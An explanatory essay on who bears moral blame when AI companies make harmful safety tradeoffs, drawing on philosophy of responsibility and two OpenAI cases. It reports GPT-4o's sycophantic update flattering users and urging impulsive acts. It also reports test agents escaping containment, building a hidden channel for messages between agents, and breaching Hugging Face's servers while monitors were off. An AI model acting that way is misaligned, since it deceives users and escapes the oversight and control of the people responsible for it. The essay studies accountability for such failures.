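# Who Is Morally Responsible When an AI Company Makes a Harmful Safety Tradeoff

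## What it takes to be to blame, and why companies make blame hard to place

An AI company makes a safety tradeoff when it accepts more risk of harm to other people in exchange for something else, such as an earlier release or a lower cost. If people are then harmed, the candidates for blame include the company and its executives, directors, engineers and investors. The question is part of an older debate in moral philosophy, law and political science about harm done by organisations, where a decision can pass through so many people that none of them seems to have made it.

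In an invented case, a company built an assistant to answer questions about household medicines. Its testers asked for six weeks of testing and got ten days. The assistant recommended a dangerous dose for a child in 3 of 400 trial conversations, and the testers reported this and advised delaying the release. Their manager, who had to fit the findings of twelve teams onto one page, wrote "rare dosing error, monitoring in place". The chief executive read the page, knew that a rival would launch within the month, and approved the release. The directors had agreed to the launch date in the spring and never asked about testing. An investor would make its next payment only if the company launched before the end of the quarter. Two months after the release, a child died of an overdose that the assistant had recommended.

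Almost everyone in this story is responsible for the death in some sense of the word. Much of the disagreement about such cases comes from people using different senses without noticing.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), Porter, Ryan and colleagues break down the statement "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O". They borrow their main distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

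The broadest sense of responsibility is causal. A is causally responsible for O if A was a cause of O, even if it was not the only or biggest cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The manager's one-page summary was a cause of the death if it belonged to a set of conditions that were together enough to bring the death about, but would not have been enough without the summary. The chief executive's approval easily meets this test. So does the act of the parent who followed the assistant's advice, but hardly anyone would blame the parent on that ground alone.

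Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, such as testing or oversight. Companies can assign these duties badly. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be achievable with the support available and should not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example is an engineer whose orders to deliver on time conflict with a duty to make the product acceptably safe. The testers with ten days were in roughly that position.

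Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law requires someone to pay, stop an activity or be punished. It can exist without blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's wrong despite having done nothing wrong. Someone can also be to blame without being liable, because plenty of bad conduct is lawful.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to deal with something from now on, regardless of who was at fault before. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated on a five-point scale how responsible different groups should be for addressing a range of AI risks. They gave developers of general-purpose AI the highest ratings, rated governments and regulators high as well, and rated users moderately responsible at most. These ratings concern who should act, and they aren't evidence that any developer has already done something wrong.

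When people ask who is morally responsible for a harmful release, they mean responsibility in the remaining sense, blameworthiness. A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame for something they did or failed to do.

Accountability, which people often confuse with blame, means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take their definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or an oversight committee. They point out that an institution may make someone accountable because of their wealth or position in the hierarchy, even if they did not directly cause the harm.

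Confusing these senses harms people. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. Porter and colleagues accept that the car's safety driver was negligent. But she alone carried criminal liability, even though investigators had documented engineering failures, and Uber's self-driving unit faced no charge. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human nearest to the accident absorbs the blame for the failure of a whole system. The driver was causally close to the death and had the role of last safeguard, but neither fact shows that she was the most to blame.

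### The conditions for blame

Philosophers argue about the details, but most accounts share a core. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to act otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care. For the purpose of judging a company's decision, this comes to three conditions:

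- a wrongful act or omission that contributed to the harm;
- enough control over what happened;
- knowledge of the danger, which the person either had or should have had.

The words "should have had" are important here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a dispute over whether people must be aware that their conduct is wrong to deserve blame for it, or whether being able to become aware is enough. If awareness is required, an executive who never asks hard questions is safe from blame. Most people find that hard to accept, and the usual reply is that some ignorance is itself blameworthy.

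In the medicine assistant case, the testers had the knowledge that blame requires but lacked control, since they could advise a delay but not order one. Perhaps they should have gone over their manager's head, but it is not obvious that they did anything wrong.

The manager knew about the dosing error too, and chose the words that the chief executive read. The condition in doubt is whether the manager acted wrongly. Condensing twelve reports was the manager's job, and "rare" is a fair word for 3 in 400. But it is a very poor guide to the consequences, because if a million people each had one such conversation, about 7,500 would get a dangerous recommendation. The summary could have been a lie, carelessness, or ordinary office writing.

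The chief executive had the most control and plainly made the decision, but will claim ignorance because the page mentioned a rare error with monitoring in place and did not mention a recommendation to delay. The directors can say the same, and each can add that one vote could not have stopped the launch. Their fault, if any, is an omission. The investor knew nothing about doses and approved no product, but it did set a deadline that made delay expensive. Whether that was wrong depends on what an investor ought to foresee about the effect of its terms.

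So no one had both the knowledge and the authority. Each defence has some merit, but a child has died because of a release that people deliberately approved.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where many officials contribute in many ways to a policy, which makes it difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought the two usual responses both "distort the notion of responsibility".

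One simple response is to blame whoever is at the top, and Max Weber is its best-known advocate. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, an anonymous set of student notes on the 1980 article, Thompson objected that real authority seldom runs in a clean chain and that leaders have imperfect control over their subordinates. He had a further worry, which he repeats in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for others at fault often stops there. If the medicine company's chief executive apologises and everyone moves on, nobody finds out how "we advise delay" became "monitoring in place".

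The other response is to blame everyone, or the organisation alone. Thompson objects that this either makes all the members equally to blame or excuses them all. The tester who advised delay would be judged the same as the manager who left that advice out. Thompson doesn't object to fining or condemning an organisation, but he rejects the idea that *only* the organisation should answer for the harm.

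Thompson proposes that we keep judging individuals, but more carefully. He holds them responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. These criteria allow for degrees. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the essay, Thompson (2004) notes that one official can be more responsible than another without owing correspondingly more compensation.

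Whether we can hold a particular person responsible then depends largely on how we describe what they are responsible for. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses the example of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage as a whole, but we can begin to identify people who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, in the case of the medicine assistant, we can easily say who left the testers' advice off the page, even though there is no good answer to who killed the child. The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility*, a teaching page on AI projects, similarly says that even where no individual is responsible for a system's overall behaviour, particular people can still be responsible for carrying out a thorough risk assessment or for checking a ready-made model before they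 reuse it.

Thompson is just as strict about excuses. Executives can be to blame for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when an organisation rewards people for finishing fast. And officials who say they "had no choice" usually mean that they disliked their options. The chief executive, for example, could have released the assistant with questions about children's doses switched off.

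This assigns individuals much of the blame that the harm seems to call for, but not all of it. Thompson concedes that even after everyone has been given as much blame as possible, the enormity of the outcome can still exceed the sum of what the individuals did. The remainder is a blame shortfall, and several of the positions below disagree about whether it is real. Thompson responds by looking at how the organisation was designed. Somebody decided that twelve reports would go onto one page and that testers would have no route to the board. People who know that such a structure is dangerous, and who have the power to change it, can be to blame for leaving it alone. Because past designers are often as numerous and as hard to trace as past decision-makers, he also wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance, so that next time it is clear whose job it was.

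### What computing adds

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, and she revisited it with Cooper and other colleagues in 2022. She argued that the problem arises because the most visible causes of an accident often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". She found many hands at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person answering for every development decision. Within a company, separate groups write separate parts, often building on code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of it runs on hardware that can also fail.

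The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up on accident reports among the causes. The engineers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the case and found it hard to blame a single person.

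Nissenbaum described three more barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable. People blame the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Software firms claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them, often in the terms of service.

Machine learning makes blame even harder to place. Cooper and colleagues describe a chain in which one group defines the task, another chooses the data, others train and select the model, and others monitor it after release, often starting from a model that a different company built. Any of them may have introduced the fault. Statistical systems also have an expected error rate, so a developer can present a harmful mistake as one of the errors that were bound to occur. But if the medicine company knew that its assistant gave a dangerous answer in about 1 conversation in 130, it accepted that such errors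 would happen when it released the product, even though it couldn't predict which conversations would contain them. Cooper and colleagues also regard tracing a harm back through the chain as a technical challenge that people can meet.

### Who decides what in an AI company

Real AI companies divide the work much as the invented one does. Research and engineering teams build a system, safety teams test it, and executives decide whether to release it. For the most capable systems, the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the job of recommending safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, so on paper the executives decide and the advisers have no veto. A board committee, which OpenAI (2025) dates to May 2024, oversees the decisions.

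A company can have clear procedures for managing risk without making clear who is responsible for each risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 90% for having a risk committee of managers and 75% for its rules on when to go ahead, but zero for naming a person who owns each key risk. Less is known about decisions on systems that a company uses only internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that rules for those decisions may be largely absent.

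Investors are usually further from the decisions. Some hold board seats or contractual rights over certain company decisions, on terms that differ from deal to deal. More often they exert influence through money and deadlines. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that investors could put a price on risk but more often put one on speed. They also observe that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop a release. They would ask of every harmful decision which named person could have stopped it, and which named person or body answers for going ahead. Those questions are a good way to find the people with control, but they don't establish what those people knew or whether they did wrong.

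Six answers are possible when such a company's safety tradeoff harms people:

- The company itself is to blame, because an organisation can form judgements and act on them as an agent in its own right.
- The executives and directors are to blame, because they had the authority to prevent the harm.
- The engineers and other staff share the blame, because they knowingly helped to build and release the product.
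- The investors share the blame, because they financed the company and pushed it to hurry.
- All of them are to blame in part, each according to what they did, knew and could have changed.
- Part of the blame falls on no one, because the individual faults add up to less than the wrong, or because the AI system acted in a way that nobody foresaw or controlled.

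## Two OpenAI safety decisions and the people who took part in them

These answers can be applied to two real episodes at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2024 and 2025 the company released and then updated GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people came to use. In 2026 it tested how well several of its models could hack, and two of them broke into another company's computers. One of the two, which OpenAI had no plans to release, carried out most of the break-in.

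OpenAI has admitted a good deal about both episodes. Other facts come from journalists, whose sources are mostly anonymous employees. The most serious claim about a named individual comes from people who are suing the company.

### The release of GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One unnamed source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Another unnamed source, who worked on the testing team, said the team had completed the tests in one week, which was little time but enough. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

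So the dispute is more about whether hurrying made the testing worse than about whether the testing was hurried. That is hard to settle because the tests looked for catastrophic dangers, such as help with making weapons, while the harms that later brought OpenAI to court involved users who confided in ChatGPT while in distress. The company might have learned nothing about those harms from another month of weapons-related tests.

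In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, that Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google, and that he personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to test it. In November 2025 seven more suits, four of them over deaths, alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into one week. Another suit filed that December accuses Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, of approving the release even though it knew the tests had been shortened.

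OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. It argued in a court filing that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that it had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company called the November cases heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to support.

The allegation about Altman is the most important one in these suits for deciding blame. If it is true, one person had the authority to delay the launch, heard a request for delay from people who knew more about the risks than he did, and refused it to beat a rival by a day. The chief executive in the invented medicine case, by contrast, never heard that anyone had asked for a delay. Altman could simply have launched some weeks later and let Google go first. But this is the plaintiffs' account, and the Washington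 Post's sources made the weaker claim that leaders applied pressure to meet a date. Altman's blame would also depend on what the safety staff wanted the extra time to look for, since he would not have learned of a risk to vulnerable teenagers from a request for more weapons tests.

### The April 2025 update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of a decision it made about the same model a year later. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

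The problem seems to have come from the combination of several changes in the update, each of which had looked like an improvement when staff tested it alone. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not report sycophancy as such, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite their concerns because users had liked it, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

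"Slightly off" is a weak warning, and a reasonable person could have launched the model on the evidence available that week. The more serious fault probably lies in the earlier decision about which tests would count, because people at OpenAI had far more time to think about that than anyone had to think about the launch in the last days of April. By OpenAI's own account, its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Yet no test before launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that was bad for well-meaning users could pass them.

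OpenAI later promised three changes it could have made before April: adding tests for sycophancy, letting volunteers try some updates first, and treating personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when the numbers look good.

The company reacted quickly. It had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the company's weekly users at some 500 million, so the update reached a great many people even in a few days. Altman publicly admitted that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", Wccftech reported. His admission shows that he knew about the problem once users had noticed it, but not what he knew before the launch. In its account of the decision, OpenAI wrote only that "we decided", without naming anyone.

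Adam Raine died two weeks before the update came out, so the update cannot have contributed to his death, and this admission is not a confession about the deaths. The episode is mainly evidence of how OpenAI weighed a vague human warning against good numbers when it had no measure of the danger in question.

### The Hugging Face tests, from the first signs to the restart

The second case involves AI agents, systems that can carry out a long series of actions without a person approving each one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and several other organisations. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code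 repositories. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

Before any of the warnings, OpenAI chose not to run its automated monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI already used them on many of its training runs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they will need before release, and that it therefore tested them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. That is a fair reason to loosen the restrictions on a model's behaviour, because a model that refuses to hack cannot show how well it hacks, but it is a much weaker reason not to monitor the tests.

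According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May 2026. An internal team noticed behaviour of this kind in what OpenAI calls late May, and also saw an agent using an unauthorised channel for messages. The opinion article *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) dates the team's observation to 26 May itself and points out that the team did not shut anything down. The team could have stopped the run or made sure that the people in charge of security understood what it had seen.

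A month later, on 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The people who responded traced it to agents exchanging messages, and the staff on call concluded that the run did not need to stop. Of all the choices in the case, this one comes closest to a deliberate decision by identifiable people to accept a risk, because they had a specific alert and considered stopping the run. Accounts of their role differ slightly, however. Sabin writes that the on-call staff determined that the test could go on, while Nguyen and colleagues write that staff advised that it could. If they only advised, someone else made the decision, and that person may have known less than they did.

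How much the staff saw that day is also unclear. Nguyen and colleagues report roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, but investigators often learn the scale of a problem only afterwards. Someone who knew the scale and let the test run would bear a lot of responsibility, much more than someone who had seen a handful of odd messages.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day the security team opened an incident. The team closed off one route the agents had used and removed exposed passwords and keys. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know that the agents had built a channel for talking to one another, or why that mattered. On-call staff had traced the June alert to such a channel eight days earlier, but their finding had not reached the leaders.

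The tests resumed on 7 July, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In its account, OpenAI does not name whoever approved the restart. The decision to restart was probably the best chance to prevent the breach, because the tests had already stopped and the company only had to leave them off until it understood what had happened. Waiting would have meant a delay, but OpenAI showed a few weeks later that it could bear one when it paused some of its training for two weeks after the breach, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

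In fairness, the leaders restarted the tests only after the security team had made repairs, and OpenAI writes that it had tested the containment before the agents escaped. The agents got out by using flaws that nobody had previously reported. If the leaders can be faulted for anything, it is for not asking whether anyone had seen this behaviour before, when the company already had six weeks of evidence that would have answered the question.

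### The breach and the slow shutdown

The breach of Hugging Face lasted from 10 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, but it may be counting an earlier break-in. OpenAI reports that on 9 July one of the agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later OpenAI's security system raised another alert, and on 20 July its investigators connected the company's agents to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its involvement the next day. Nguyen and colleagues record that OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July or stop training and running them until 25 July, and that it found one last copy still active on 29 July, 64 days after the first sign.

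The days after 20 July differ morally from the weeks before. People at OpenAI can say that until then they did not understand what they were seeing. From 20 July they knew that their models had attacked another company, and some of those models kept running for days. Part of the delay may have come from the difficulty of finding every copy in a large research system. That would excuse the people doing the searching, but it would raise a question about those who had set up a laboratory where nobody could quickly turn off a dangerous model.

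Who discovered the breach is in dispute. The California attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. In its published account, OpenAI says that its own alert detected the breach and that it notified Hugging Face. The answer affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for its monitoring, though either way it found out more than a week after the breach began.

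OpenAI has been fairly frank about the earlier failures, but its wording varies. In its technical report, as Sabin quotes it, the company writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, it writes that they "should" have, and only this version concedes a fault. OpenAI also writes in the summary that the incident "should never have occurred", and that it is drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one. This suggests, though it doesn't quite prove, that the earlier rules left some doubt.

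### The warnings to executives

Up to this point, the people who knew the most were fairly junior. Top executives had some of that knowledge too, according to a New York Times report of 29 September 2026. The Business Standard version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures in response.

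If this is accurate, it is the closest either case comes to a written safety tradeoff between a specific risk and a release date. The Times saw the emails, so the exchange is reasonably well supported, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word. OpenAI's own account gives them some indirect support, because they had complained about monitoring during tests and the company later admitted that its monitors had not been running on the tests that went wrong.

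OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company is committed to safety, takes every report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also accepted that it needs to improve its safety work faster. His reply is general and doesn't explain what the executives did after reading the emails. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) relays this part of the Times report in Chinese.

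Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman is not closely involved. This doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails or approved the restart. It doesn't clear Altman either, since a chief executive who leaves security to others has still chosen whom to trust with it and what to ask them. But if the employees are right, the complaint against Altman here would be that he did not intervene personally, whereas the Raines allege that he did in 2024.

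Listening to the two employees might have prevented the breach. OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the estimate is for the monitoring system the company had in late August, after it had studied the incident and improved the system. The version available in early July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June someone received an alert and let the test continue.

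Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI later dismissed three safety staff who had worked on the investigation. The dismissals have led to a dispute over how people who raise concerns are treated.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company over the breach, but not any executives. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over such tests, which would be wrong even if no agent had escaped.

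The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs that its agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing them may not matter much to a court, but it matters a lot for blame, because someone who missed a sign is to blame only if they should have seen it.

Findings from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, give the company some support on this point. According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel found that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The panel also stresses in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps. So the engineers who saw the first signs probably did not knowingly let an attack develop.

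That does not make the harm unforeseeable, because people can fail to see a danger they had good reason to look for. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson of the incident is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". OpenAI was testing these models because it thought they might be good at breaking into computers. People could have seen that such a test needed close monitoring without predicting which company the agents would attack, or how. The panel's deeper worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. If so, competent security would have helped in this case but might not be enough to prevent future incidents.

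California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How much this proves about foresight depends on how many of those incidents happened before July. If there were thirty earlier escapes, it would be very hard to call this one a surprise. If staff found nearly all of them later, while reviewing old records, the number mostly shows how little the company had been checking.

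Other developers had similar incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems without permission. These were smaller than the Hugging Face breach. Sabin notes that Meta also disclosed an incident. This makes OpenAI's people slightly less blameworthy, since it suggests that capable researchers elsewhere had also failed to expect the problem. But Anthropic found its incidents in records it already had, and any of these companies could have looked sooner.

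### Who took part, and what they are known to have done

In the table, "admitted" means OpenAI has said so, "reported" means journalists or outside writers have said so, and "alleged" means the claim comes from a lawsuit.

| Participant | Known or claimed choices | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Brought the 2024 release forward and overruled safety staff (alleged) | Whether he did so, and which risks the staff had raised; OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death |
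| Other OpenAI leaders in 2024 | Set a May date that put pressure on testing (reported) | Whether the tests suffered; OpenAI says it cut no corners |
| Safety testers in 2024 | Completed the tests in about a week (reported); asked for more time (alleged) | Whether more time would have revealed the dangers that the lawsuits concern |
| Microsoft | Approved the release knowing that OpenAI had shortened the tests (alleged) | What it knew and whether it could have stopped the release |
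| Expert testers in 2025 | Said that the April update felt slightly off (admitted) | How strongly they put it, and to whom |
| Whoever approved the April 2025 update | Launched despite the testers' doubts (admitted) | Who they were, and who had left sycophancy out of the tests |
| **Hugging Face** | | |
| Two employees | Warned executives by email about poor monitoring (reported) | Whether acting on the warning would have prevented the breach |
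| Executives who replied | Put the release schedule first (reported) | Who they were and what they did next; OpenAI says it takes all concerns seriously |
| Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey | Made many everyday security decisions (reported) | Whether either had a part in the reply or the restart |
| Sam Altman | Was not closely involved in security (reported) | Whether he should have been |
| The team that saw the first signs in May | Noticed unauthorised activity (admitted) and did not shut the run down (reported) | Whether it should have understood what it saw |
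| On-call staff on 27 June | Concluded that the test could continue (admitted) | Whether they decided this or only advised it, and how much they had seen |
| Leaders of the July response | Fixed the known faults without knowing about the earlier signs (admitted) | Whether they should have found out |
| Whoever approved the restart on 7 July | Resumed the tests without the monitors running (admitted) | Who it was, and whether they had heard of the employees' warnings |

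## The view that the company itself is to blame

When people say that OpenAI rushed a launch or missed a warning, they usually blame the company without having a particular employee in mind. Several philosophers think this way of talking is literally true. On their view, a company can be a corporate agent, an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them itself, and it can deserve blame of its own. This blame is in addition to any that its members deserve, so the view does not imply the position Thompson rejected, that only the organisation is responsible for the harm.

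### French on how a company acts

The philosopher Peter French gave the best-known early defence of this view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He relied on a common account of action, which holds that people act intentionally when they act for reasons of their own. If a company can have reasons of its own, it can also act intentionally and becomes a candidate for blame.

French found these reasons in what he called a company's internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of who reports to whom and who may decide what, and rules, including the company's basic policies, for recognising which decisions count as the company's. When employees act in their assigned roles and carry out company policy, their acts together make up an act of the company, done for the company's reasons.

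The chief executive in the medicine case might have approved the release mainly to earn a bonus, and the directors might have agreed to the launch date because they wanted the meeting to end. Whatever their motives, the company's reason for launching was to reach the market before its rival, because that was the purpose of the plan its officers approved under its rules. If an engineer had released the assistant without permission, that would not have been the company's act, on French's account.

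An organizational chart is not enough to make a company an agent, though. Anyone could draw up a chart that assigned posts to complete strangers, and this would not create a new agent. The rules matter only if people treat them as binding, and companies often depart from their official procedures. Finding out an AI company's real decision structure would require asking who has ever delayed a launch, as well as who is entitled to.

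Even then, French's argument shows only that a company can act intentionally, which isn't enough to make it blameworthy. A dog also acts for its own reasons, in some sense, and nobody thinks it deserves moral blame.

### Pettit's three conditions

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit tried to close that gap in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He held that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

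- value relevance: the agent faces a significant choice between options that are better or worse, or right or wrong;
- value judgement: it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge those options;
- value sensitivity: it has enough control to act on its judgement.

The dog fails on value judgement. A person with a compulsion may judge that an act is wrong, but fails on value sensitivity.

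Companies easily meet the condition of value relevance, since releasing a product that sometimes recommends dangerous doses is a value-relevant choice. Pettit thinks they can also meet the condition of value judgement. The members of a company can put a safety question on the agenda, gather evidence about it and agree on an answer that counts as the company's. Some companies never do this, but they could, just as a thoughtless person could stop and think.

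Value sensitivity is harder to establish, because a company acts only through people who control their own actions. If an engineer decides whether to press the release button, the company may seem to have nothing left to control. Pettit responds with the analogy of a sealed flask of boiling water. When the flask cracks, a particular molecule has struck the glass at a weak point. But the boiling also explains the crack, because it made it nearly certain that some molecule would do so. Similarly, an engineer controls whether she presses the button, while the company's plans and procedures ensure that somebody will.

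The comparison works well for routine tasks but less well for decisions by top executives. The medicine company's procedures didn't make it nearly certain that somebody would approve the launch, because approval depended on what the chief executive chose to do with a one-page summary.

In a later work, *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, Pettit stresses that incorporated bodies are agents in a straightforward sense, while unincorporated groups are not. A company can be "conversable" because it has people authorised to speak for it, so others can question it, rely on its promises and complain when it breaks them. An AI company that publishes rules for testing its models has told the public what to expect from it, which a crowd could not do however much its members had in common.

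### How three refusals can become a launch

Pettit's most distinctive argument concerns cases where a group's decision differs from what its members think. For example, a committee of three reviewers at an AI company, Asha, Ben and Carla, might agree that the company should ship a product only if testing was adequate, monitoring would catch failures, and any harm that monitoring missed would be tolerable.

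| | Was testing adequate? | Would monitoring catch failures? | Would missed harm be tolerable? | Should the company ship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

If the reviewers vote directly on whether to ship, they unanimously refuse, but if they vote on each of the three conditions and let those votes decide, all three pass and the product ships. This is called the discursive dilemma: the result depends entirely on which question the reviewers vote on, even though none of them has reasoned badly or changed their mind.

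Changing the voting rule does not fully solve this problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can guarantee a consistent and complete set of group judgements while meeting three modest demands. The procedure must accept any consistent combination of individual views, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way. A committee must therefore give up one of these demands or the guarantee. For example, it can drop the third demand and treat the conditions differently from the conclusion, either by letting the votes on the conditions decide whether to ship or by voting only on whether to ship.

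According to Pettit, as Shoemaker (2019) explains in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, an organisation might choose the method that ships a product all three reviewers oppose because it needs to be consistent over time. Outsiders can't deal with a body that accepts every reason for an action one month and refuses to act the next. An organisation with a mission therefore comes under pressure to let its earlier judgements bind its later ones, even when this produces a decision that few or none of its members support.

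In a real company, the three votes might be months apart. A committee might approve the testing plan in January and the monitoring system in February, then decide in March how much harm the company would tolerate. When the product is ready in April, its release follows from those decisions. The committee might never discuss whether to release the product, so three people who would all say no might never find out that they agree.

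Pettit concludes that the judgement in favour of shipping belongs to the company. It can't be a summary of what the members think, because they all think the opposite. Pettit says that a group that binds itself in this way has "collectivized" reason, and he takes it to have a mind of its own in a fairly literal sense.

### From the dilemma to a blame shortfall

Suppose the product ships and injures people. Asha, Ben and Carla can each say that they were against shipping it. Pettit thinks individuals in a company will often have good excuses of this kind, because they could not have known what their small contribution would lead to or were under pressure. If we blame only individuals, there may be a blame shortfall. He holds that we should also blame the company, since it met the three conditions.

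He also argues, on practical grounds, that if companies could not be to blame, people would have an incentive to incorporate and arrange their affairs so that together they could do something bad without any of them being fully responsible for it.

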